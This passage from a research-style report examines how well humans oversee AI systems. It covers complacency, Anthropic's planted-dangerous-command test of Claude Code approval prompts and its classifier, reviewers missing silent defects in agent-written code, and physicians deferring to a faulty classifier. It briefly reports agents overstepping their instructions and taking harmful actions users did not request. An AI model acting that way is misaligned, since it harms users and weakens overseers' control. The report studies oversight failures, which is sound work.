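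Professional experience gives little protection against missing rare targets. Trained radiologists and airport screeners both miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those rates also depend on how well hidden the targets were, so rarity doesn't explain all of the misses.

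A recent experiment suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. One group had a T in 10% of displays and the other in 50%. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity probably has some direct effect.

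Oddly, the 10% group reported more mind wandering after displays with a target, but not clearly more after displays without one. Participants did not know in advance which kind was coming, so their answers may partly reflect how the search had just gone. They also raised more false alarms when their minds wandered, which indicates a loss of sensitivity, but the wider literature shows no reliable loss of that kind. Mind wandering probably contributes to the effect, but this experiment does not establish it as the main cause.

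### Automation complacency

People in the search experiments did the whole job themselves, whereas an overseer checks something that a machine has already checked or produced, usually while doing other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, put 40 people in a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

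After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. For comparison, people who monitored the system by hand detected over 70% of malfunctions, according to the earlier review by Gouraud and colleagues. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't cleanly test whether people pay less attention to a better system. It does suggest that people neglect automation mostly when they have other tasks to do.

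Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey similarly concluded in a 2010 review that operators move their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019). This may be a good use of attention when the automation is nearly always right, but it becomes automation complacency when people check the system less than its remaining errors warrant. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how much checking would have been right. Some researchers instead infer it from a missed failure, which Merritt and colleagues criticise as circular.

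Both experts and novices become complacent. In one eye-tracking study, operators who missed failures had looked at the automated display less than those who caught them. But other researchers moved the display to the centre of the screen and still found complacency, so people can apparently have it in front of them without taking it in. Competing tasks can't fully explain complacency either, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters had no second task and still spent less time per résumé with the good AI than with the bad one.

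### Mind wandering and reliability

If trusting a reliable system lets people's minds wander, their minds should wander more when the system is more reliable. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this on 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory who were new to the task. On each of two days, the volunteers spent about 50 minutes watching an autopilot steer a drone around 67 groups of obstacles. The autopilot chose a route into an obstacle 27 times on one day and five times on the other. Every couple of minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking.

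The volunteers trusted the better autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 for the other. Yet their minds wandered about equally often with both. Time spent watching mattered more, with unrelated thoughts rising from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. The volunteers still caught an average of 23.4 of the worse autopilot's 27 errors and 4.6 of the better one's five.

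Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability, and even the better autopilot was wrong 7% of the time. The volunteers also had to click to acknowledge every manoeuvre, so they were about equally busy on both days. This may explain why the result differs from that of a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, covered in Gouraud and colleagues' earlier review. In that study, airline automation left pilots with less to do, and their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. Mind wandering may depend less on how much people trust a system than on whether it gives them anything to do.

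Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of waiting from that of tiredness. Twelve people watched a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each significant change by the autopilot followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, people responded more slowly, and their eyes had moved less and rested longer on each spot before the change. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, but did not respond more slowly. Drifting off between events and growing drowsy seem to show up as different eye movements, and a rest might help more with drowsiness than with drifting off.

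The experiment measured disengagement only indirectly, by assuming that longer waits produce it. About 90% of judgements were correct, and neither longer waits nor more time on task clearly changed accuracy. But this figure leaves out the changes that people did not respond to, around a tenth of the total, and vigilance researchers usually count such misses. An employer could not do much with the eye movements yet, since at best they correctly predicted whether a response would be fast or slow 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

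### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

A programmer who approves an agent's commands is usually busy with something else and almost never sees a dangerous request. The search experiments and the complacency experiments both suggest that such a programmer would check poorly. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested this on a large scale.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto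 mode, in which a separate AI classifier decides whether each action may go ahead.

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the commands that only one of them caught let us calculate how many both caught and how many both missed.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
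| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an action had needed approval from both the classifier and the testers, all 1,053 testers together would have added only six catches to the classifier's 937.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. The drop is consistent with fading attention, but some testers may have reasonably expected the next prompt to be harmless after seeing fifty harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, sessions with many prompts may have had more testers who approved things quickly.

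Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so neither fatigue nor a long run of safe prompts explains most of the failure very well. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or cared little about what happened to a test environment. Some may have read the command without recognising the danger, which paying more attention would not fix. A comparison group told to look for dangerous commands would have helped to separate these explanations.

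The experiment also doesn't show how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless actions. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, so the classifier wasn't blocking everything. But that version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The post calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

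Anthropic's usage data suggest that such people are rare. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and many have arranged to see fewer of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions through which an agent can do almost anything on a computer. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. The share with a standing permission was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

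The company also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that automated checking would become the default. New sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began using it on 14 August unless people had set another default, and in October the company said it would extend the change to most Claude apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People who no longer see routine prompts will then have to judge the most suspicious ones, much as Bainbridge's operators had to take over when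 the plant was already in trouble. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason. The study is strong evidence that overseers disengaged, or at least checked very poorly, but it is no evidence that they quit. Anthropic designed the approval job and then took most of it away from them because a machine did it better. The machine was better at spotting dangerous commands. The experiment did not vary how well the agent wrote code, so it can't show whether people check less as their agent surpasses them at coding.

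### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent proposes.

A plan describes what the agent intends to do while it is still easy to change course. Judging it depends largely on knowing what the user wants, so a user who writes worse code than the agent can still see that it has proposed to build the wrong thing. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way and asks about a single technical step, whose effect may not be clear from the text. People may well keep scrutinising decisions they can understand and influence, which would be a reason to give overseers fewer, larger decisions.

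The rejection rates alone don't establish this. Plans may need changing more often than commands, and people who ask for a plan may already be more careful. Like any override rate, the 39% also doesn't show whether users catch the flawed plans. Anthropic could test this by planting known flaws in some plans, as it did with the commands.

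## Whether experts can find the errors of a stronger system

A user can often reject an agent's plan just by knowing what they wanted, but a reviewer needs to understand finished work to find a mistake in it. The agent may understand that work better than the reviewer does, and giving reviewers bonuses or breaks doesn't add to what they know.

### Limits on what effort can find

Yin and colleagues assume that full effort finds every error. To relax this, let m be the share of errors that a reviewer finds at full effort, so that q(e) = me. With a reward R for each correct output and the same cost of effort as before, e²/2, the reviewer chooses effort e = Rpm and catches an average of Rp²m² errors per output. The m is squared because a less able reviewer finds fewer errors with the same effort, and so has less reason to make the effort.

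Suppose that p = 0.1 and R = 5. A reviewer who could find every error works at half effort and catches 50 of the 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. If a new version of the system makes as many errors but subtler ones, so that m falls to 0.2, the same reviewer works at a tenth of full effort and catches two. A conscientious reviewer who worked at full effort would catch 20 and miss 80.

The reviewer may not realise that they are missing errors. Catching 20 errors in 1,000 outputs feels the same whether the system made 20 or 100, so the reviewer could naturally conclude that the system has become reliable and needs less checking.

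### Plausible code with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. They said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or once the system had done well for a while. Some did this on purpose, while others noticed only afterwards, like the person who discovered that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. One said that even a long exchange can be mindless if the user only answers "yes" or "no" and asks the AI to fix whatever didn't work.

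The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. In the remaining two, the defect made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

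Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.1 when they had and 3.5 when they hadn't.

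Programming skill made a large difference. Self-rated beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Everyone reviewed the same kinds of planted errors, so q differed while p stayed the same. This is the closest the experiment comes to varying the capability gap. The size of the difference is uncertain because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and each person reviewed just two silent defects. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so delegating a lot of work to agents doesn't seem to teach people how to check it.

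Low effort explains some of the misses, but not all of them. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks:

| What happened to the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant fixed it | 28 |
| The participant ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
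| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

One task required code to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code would probably not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The six participants who ran only the compulsory check look disengaged. The 23 who made generic checks may have been lazy, or may not have known what else to try. But the participants in the last three rows of the table, who account for a third of the misses, had thought about what might go wrong and still missed the defect. One participant admitted to having "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation".

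Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their extra checks better and read the results more accurately, but made them no more often than before, having already made them in over 90% of tasks. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks. Even when they had just learned that the agent's code could be wrong in hidden ways, participants still missed about half of the defects.

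A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

An employer would struggle to tell from reviewers' behavior whether they were checking well. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the ones where they missed it, but the time needed to repair a defect must account for part of the gap. Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), presumably reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate whether a reviewer was checking well.

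The reviewers checked small functions with planted defects, and most of them could have written the code themselves. A reviewer facing thousands of lines in an unfamiliar language would probably do worse.

### Finding the error and then giving way

An expert can also reach the right answer and abandon it when the system disagrees. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI classifier for each. The instructions gave the classifier's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also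 paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half had to listen and answer first, and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this second procedure "cognitive forcing". It is meant to make people examine the AI's answer more critically by having them commit to a view first.

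With the AI's help, the physicians were right 81% of the time in the first block, less often than the AI alone. Their accuracy fell to 58% in the last block. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than they did unaided. Tiredness doesn't explain the decline, because unaided accuracy didn't drop significantly in the group that answered first.

Answering before seeing the recommendation didn't help. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven, so the trial is stronger evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

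In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong. A physician whose first answer differed from the AI's was therefore right, and every switch to the AI's answer replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The physicians who switched were still engaged in the task, since they had listened and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the AI.

Given what the physicians knew, deferring to the system on any one recording was reasonable. If a physician is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, then a 96% accurate system is right in six out of seven disagreements. But the number of disagreements should have made them suspicious. Such a physician would disagree with a system as accurate as advertised on about two recordings in ten, and with the broken one on eight. The physicians who answered first were in the best position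 to notice this, but only a third of them reported a decline in reliability when asked whether the system had changed, compared with 42% of the other group. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned a decline without being asked about changes.

Many of the physicians may have blamed themselves. In the group that first answered without the AI, confidence in those answers fell from block to block, although the answers got no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt their own judgement before they doubted the AI. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because average confidence fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale over the session, and trust in the AI fell by about as much (0.37).

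Feedback might not have helped them either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians judged how well a treatment worked for patients an AI had classified as more or less sensitive to it. They struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

The AI was weaker than the physicians for most of the heart-sound trial, so the trial mainly shows how people respond when a system they trust breaks down. The problem is harder when the AI is stronger than the expert, because deferring to it is usually right and the expert gets little practice at keeping their own judgment when the two disagree.

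### Mistaking correct work for error

Experts who do keep to their own answer when a strong system disagrees are often mistaken. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, at first seemed to have got several of them wrong. When the researchers checked with the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

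The same thing happened on a larger scale with published physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six of these benchmarks, with each problem going to someone who worked in its subfield. They traced 194 to faulty questions or reference answers that people had written, and 95 to the grading. Only 19, about 6%, were real mistakes by the model. The grading errors came mainly from automatic graders, one of which gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal.

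The 6% figure is somewhat inflated because, on four of the six benchmarks, the auditors checked only questions where the grader had rejected every one of the model's attempts. When a strong model fails a question every time, the question may well be broken, so these questions were more likely to be broken than the rest.

Still, simple arithmetic predicts that most objections to a strong system will be wrong. If f is again the chance that an expert rejects a sound output, the share of rejections that are justified is

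pq / (pq + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an expert wrongly rejects 5% of a system's correct outputs. If the system errs on 20% of its outputs and the expert catches 80% of the errors, 1,000 outputs produce 160 justified rejections and 40 unjustified ones. If the error rate falls to 2% and the expert still catches 80% of errors, there are 16 justified rejections and 49 unjustified ones. If the remaining errors are also so subtle that the expert catches only 20% of them, just four of the expert's 53 rejections are justified. Acting on every doubt then does more harm than good unless a missed error is at least 12 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

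This makes checking discouraging as well as unproductive. A reviewer may spend a day building an objection, only to find that the mistake was their own. After a few such days, they may stop objecting.

When Astra's answer didn't match their own, the physicists went over the problem again instead of rejecting the answer outright, and they could then tell who had made the mistake. Experts may be able to settle a disagreement between two worked solutions even when they wouldn't have spotted the error if they had seen only the flawed one. But someone has to produce the second solution, and for these problems that took an expert a day, which is the same work the AI had saved.

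### How lost practice lowers q

The share of errors that a reviewer could find at full effort, m, can also fall because the reviewer loses skill. Bainbridge's operators lost their skills when automatic controls took over, and people who hand their work to an AI may lose theirs. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues complained of coding skills "getting rusty". In the model above, the number of errors caught is proportional to m², so a reviewer whose m falls by a fifth catches 36% fewer errors for the same reward.

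The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. The endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI misses some adenomas, and the endoscopist has to find those without its help.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and the drop remained after adjustment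 for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, with no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. For example, the centres' workload grew after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. They took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have searched faster, though the study has no data on search times. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also saw the largest drops, which can happen by chance when unusually high rates return to normal. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), urged caution about blaming AI alone.

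The examinations with the AI switched on give another reason for doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, such systems raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the endoscopists had only come to depend on the AI, they should have found adenomas at least as often with it as they had before. The lower rate could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the endoscopists may have been rushed. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had already weakened the endoscopists in the comparison group.

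Even if the AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had between 8 and 39 years of experience and had used the AI for about three months. When discussing other possible causes, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in so short a time. They propose that the drop occurred because people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. This kind of disengagement might disappear much sooner than a lost skill would come back.

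Other evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal about these systems. Budzyń and colleagues call for a randomised crossover trial, in which the same doctors would work for a time with AI and for a time without it. Such a trial would help settle the matter. For now, the idea that using AI lowers an expert's ability to catch its errors is reasonable but poorly tested.

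People never acquiring the skill could be a bigger problem than experts losing it. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first research projects for young physicists. They think assigning such problems for their results no longer makes sense, though a student could still work through one as an exercise. The physicists who found the flaws in their own solutions had trained on calculations like these.

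### Work that is easier to check than to do

A capability gap lowers q only when checking work takes much the same ability as producing it. In mathematics, checking often takes less ability, because a proof can be written in a formal language such as Lean, and a small computer program can then verify that every step follows from the rules. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the "dying percolation conjecture" among the open problems that AI agents have solved. Both solutions come with formal proofs, so an overseer can rely on them without being able to follow the arguments.

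The overseer still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. An error in a definition can mean that a valid proof proves the wrong theorem, and finding that error takes expertise. But the check gets harder only when the statement is more complicated, not when the proof is cleverer.

An answer that is easy to grade may still be hard to check. Chandra and colleagues had the agents give their answers as numbers, which a computer could grade instantly only because a physicist had already done the calculation. A new calculation has no answer key, so checking it may mean repeating it. The one problem that Astra failed was easier to check. It asked for a differential equation that produces a given curve, and anyone who receives a candidate equation can solve it and compare the curves, which is much easier than finding the equation.

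Computer code falls somewhere in between. The charge and refund that exposed the defect in the billing task required understanding only what the code was for, not how it worked. Overseers can keep that understanding even as the agent becomes more capable. But participants fixed the billing defect 75% of the time and a defect in another task only 8% of the time, so a good test can be hard to think of. Tests also cover only the cases someone thought to include, and several participants took a passing check as proof that the code was correct.

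When the task is listening to a heart or searching a bowel, the overseer has no such shortcut at the moment of decision and has to listen or look again, using the same skill at which the AI may be better. Where a shortcut exists, it may reveal only one kind of error. A laboratory can test whether a growth the AI marked was an adenoma, but testing the marked growths can't reveal one that the AI missed.

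## When deferring to the AI is the better decision

An overseer may disagree with a stronger system's answer without being able to find a flaw in it, and must then decide whose judgement to follow. Deferring to the system is usually the right choice when it is much more accurate than the overseer, even though doing so can look like a failure of duty. If the system is right in almost every case, the employer may do better to end the review than to try to improve it.

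### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose that an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time, a person does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the person is just as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. In 10,000 questions, only the AI is wrong 90 times and only the person is wrong 990 times. They therefore disagree on 1,080 questions, or 10.8%, and the person is right in about 8% of those disagreements.

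A person who overrode the AI in every disagreement would raise the error rate from 1% to 10%, their own rate. But the 1,080 disagreements include 90 of the AI's 100 errors, so someone who re-examined every disagreement and settled it correctly would cut the error rate to 0.1%.

If the second look is equally reliable whichever side is right, though, it must settle more than 91.7% of the disagreements correctly to do better than always deferring. Overriding the AI only on clear proof helps. For example, if the second look exposes half of the AI's 90 errors in these disagreements and wrongly overturns 1% of its 990 correct answers, about 65 errors remain in total, instead of 100.

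A person who is right 75% of the time disagrees with the AI on 2,550 questions and is right on only 75, or about 3%. Examining the disagreements would still cover 75% of the AI's errors, but the second look would now have to be right more than 97% of the time to do better than deferring to the AI. In both examples, the person also has to answer all 10,000 questions independently to find the disagreements.

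These are averages, and a person sometimes has much better evidence than usual. A radiologist who notices that the software has read the wrong patient's scan should overrule it, however accurate it normally is.

The assumption that human and AI errors are independent is often wrong. In Alex Moehring's study, for example, radiologists often relied on the same information as the AI. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its prediction made them less accurate than seeing none, Moehring explains in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*).

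This table shows what happens when the errors overlap. The AI is right 99% of the time throughout, so it makes 100 errors in 10,000 questions.

| Person's accuracy | Chance that the person is right when the AI is wrong | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the person is right | AI errors that the person shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% (independent errors) | 1,080 | 90 (8.3%) | 10 |
| 75% | 75% (independent errors) | 2,550 | 75 (2.9%) | 25 |
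| 90% | 50% | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 50 |
| 90% | 10% | 920 | 10 (1.1%) | 90 |

When the person's errors overlap with the AI's, deferring becomes a slightly better policy and examining the disagreements a much worse one. In the last row, the disagreements contain only a tenth of the AI's errors. Agreement also stops being reassuring, because 0.99% of the answers on which both agree are wrong, which is hardly lower than the AI's own error rate. When the errors are independent, only 0.11% of those answers are wrong.

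A person who is right 90% of the time overall would be right in only 100 of 1,100 disagreements with the AI, even if they were right every time the AI was wrong. The AI makes so few errors that most disagreements must come from the person's mistakes.

### How people and AI perform together

In experiments, people often do worse with an AI than they would by always deferring to it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

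One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People scored 55% on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people get worse at choosing when to defer as the AI's lead over them grows, even though deferring is more often the right choice.

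The pattern has held since the arrival of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find newer experiments and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step of the agents' work.

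Both analyses compare the combination with the better of two measured averages. This comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher average is more likely to have been inflated by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 0.54. A more serious limitation is that participants usually chose an answer with the AI's advice, which isn't quite the same as checking its work for errors.

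In the newer analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments it drew on also differed in other ways. But the finding fits the results of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which tested how best to divide the work.

Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated 80% likely were true. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The researchers later used the results to estimate what would happen if GPT-4o were replaced by GPT-5.6 Sol,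 a leading model in mid-2026, with web search.

| Who decides | Correct with GPT-4o (measured) | Correct with GPT-5.6 Sol (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% | – |
| People, after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.9% | 86.7% |

When the AI gave a probability above 69% or below 33%, people did worse than they would have by following it. They improved on its predictions when it was unsure: when it gave a probability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. Their unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's, so they had information of their own to add.

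Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50%. This would have made sense if they had then accepted the AI's answer, but they often backed their own view instead. The main reason was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false in the first stage of the study, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

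The best arrangement left 45.5% of the statements to people with GPT-4o, but leaves them only 13.9% with Sol, and their judgement on those improves overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Having people decide every case would lower accuracy by more than three points. The Sol results come from a calculation rather than a new experiment, and they assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. People might defer to Sol more readily now. Sol's real lead may also be larger, because the researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

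### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Medicine now has examples of a much wider gap. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

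EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Suppose a physician with references reviewed the system's diagnoses of the hard cases, and the physician's errors were independent of the system's. Only the system would be right in about 53% of cases, and only the physician in about 6%. A physician who somehow knew exactly when to override could raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, but one who overrode whenever they disagreed would lower it to 36%. The gain from perfect overriding would probably be smaller in practice, since the cases the system gets wrong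 are likely to be hard for the physician too.

The study compared the system with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams that a hospital might assemble for such a case. It also didn't test the quality of treatment or what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Real patients may leave out facts that a written case supplies, or have something that isn't in any textbook.

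A model's accuracy on the final diagnosis doesn't justify deferring to it at every step. In a study of 21 general-purpose models covered by Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But the models did poorly at drawing up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor needs that list to choose the next test.

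### Too much deference and too little

Spain's VioGén system scores the risk of repeat violence in domestic abuse cases. An external audit found that police followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time, according to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites the audit and accepts that this trust may be warranted, but asks how much independent judgement is left.

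On a yes-or-no question, two equally accurate judges with independent errors would agree 95% of the time only if each were right about 97% of the time. Few people could predict future violence that well. So either the officers relied on much the same facts as the system, or many of them accepted the score without first reaching their own conclusion. Even if they deferred, they may have been right to, because the system may have predicted violence better than they could. Knowing how many of the dangerously low scores were among the 5% that officers rejected would be more useful than knowing the overall agreement rate.

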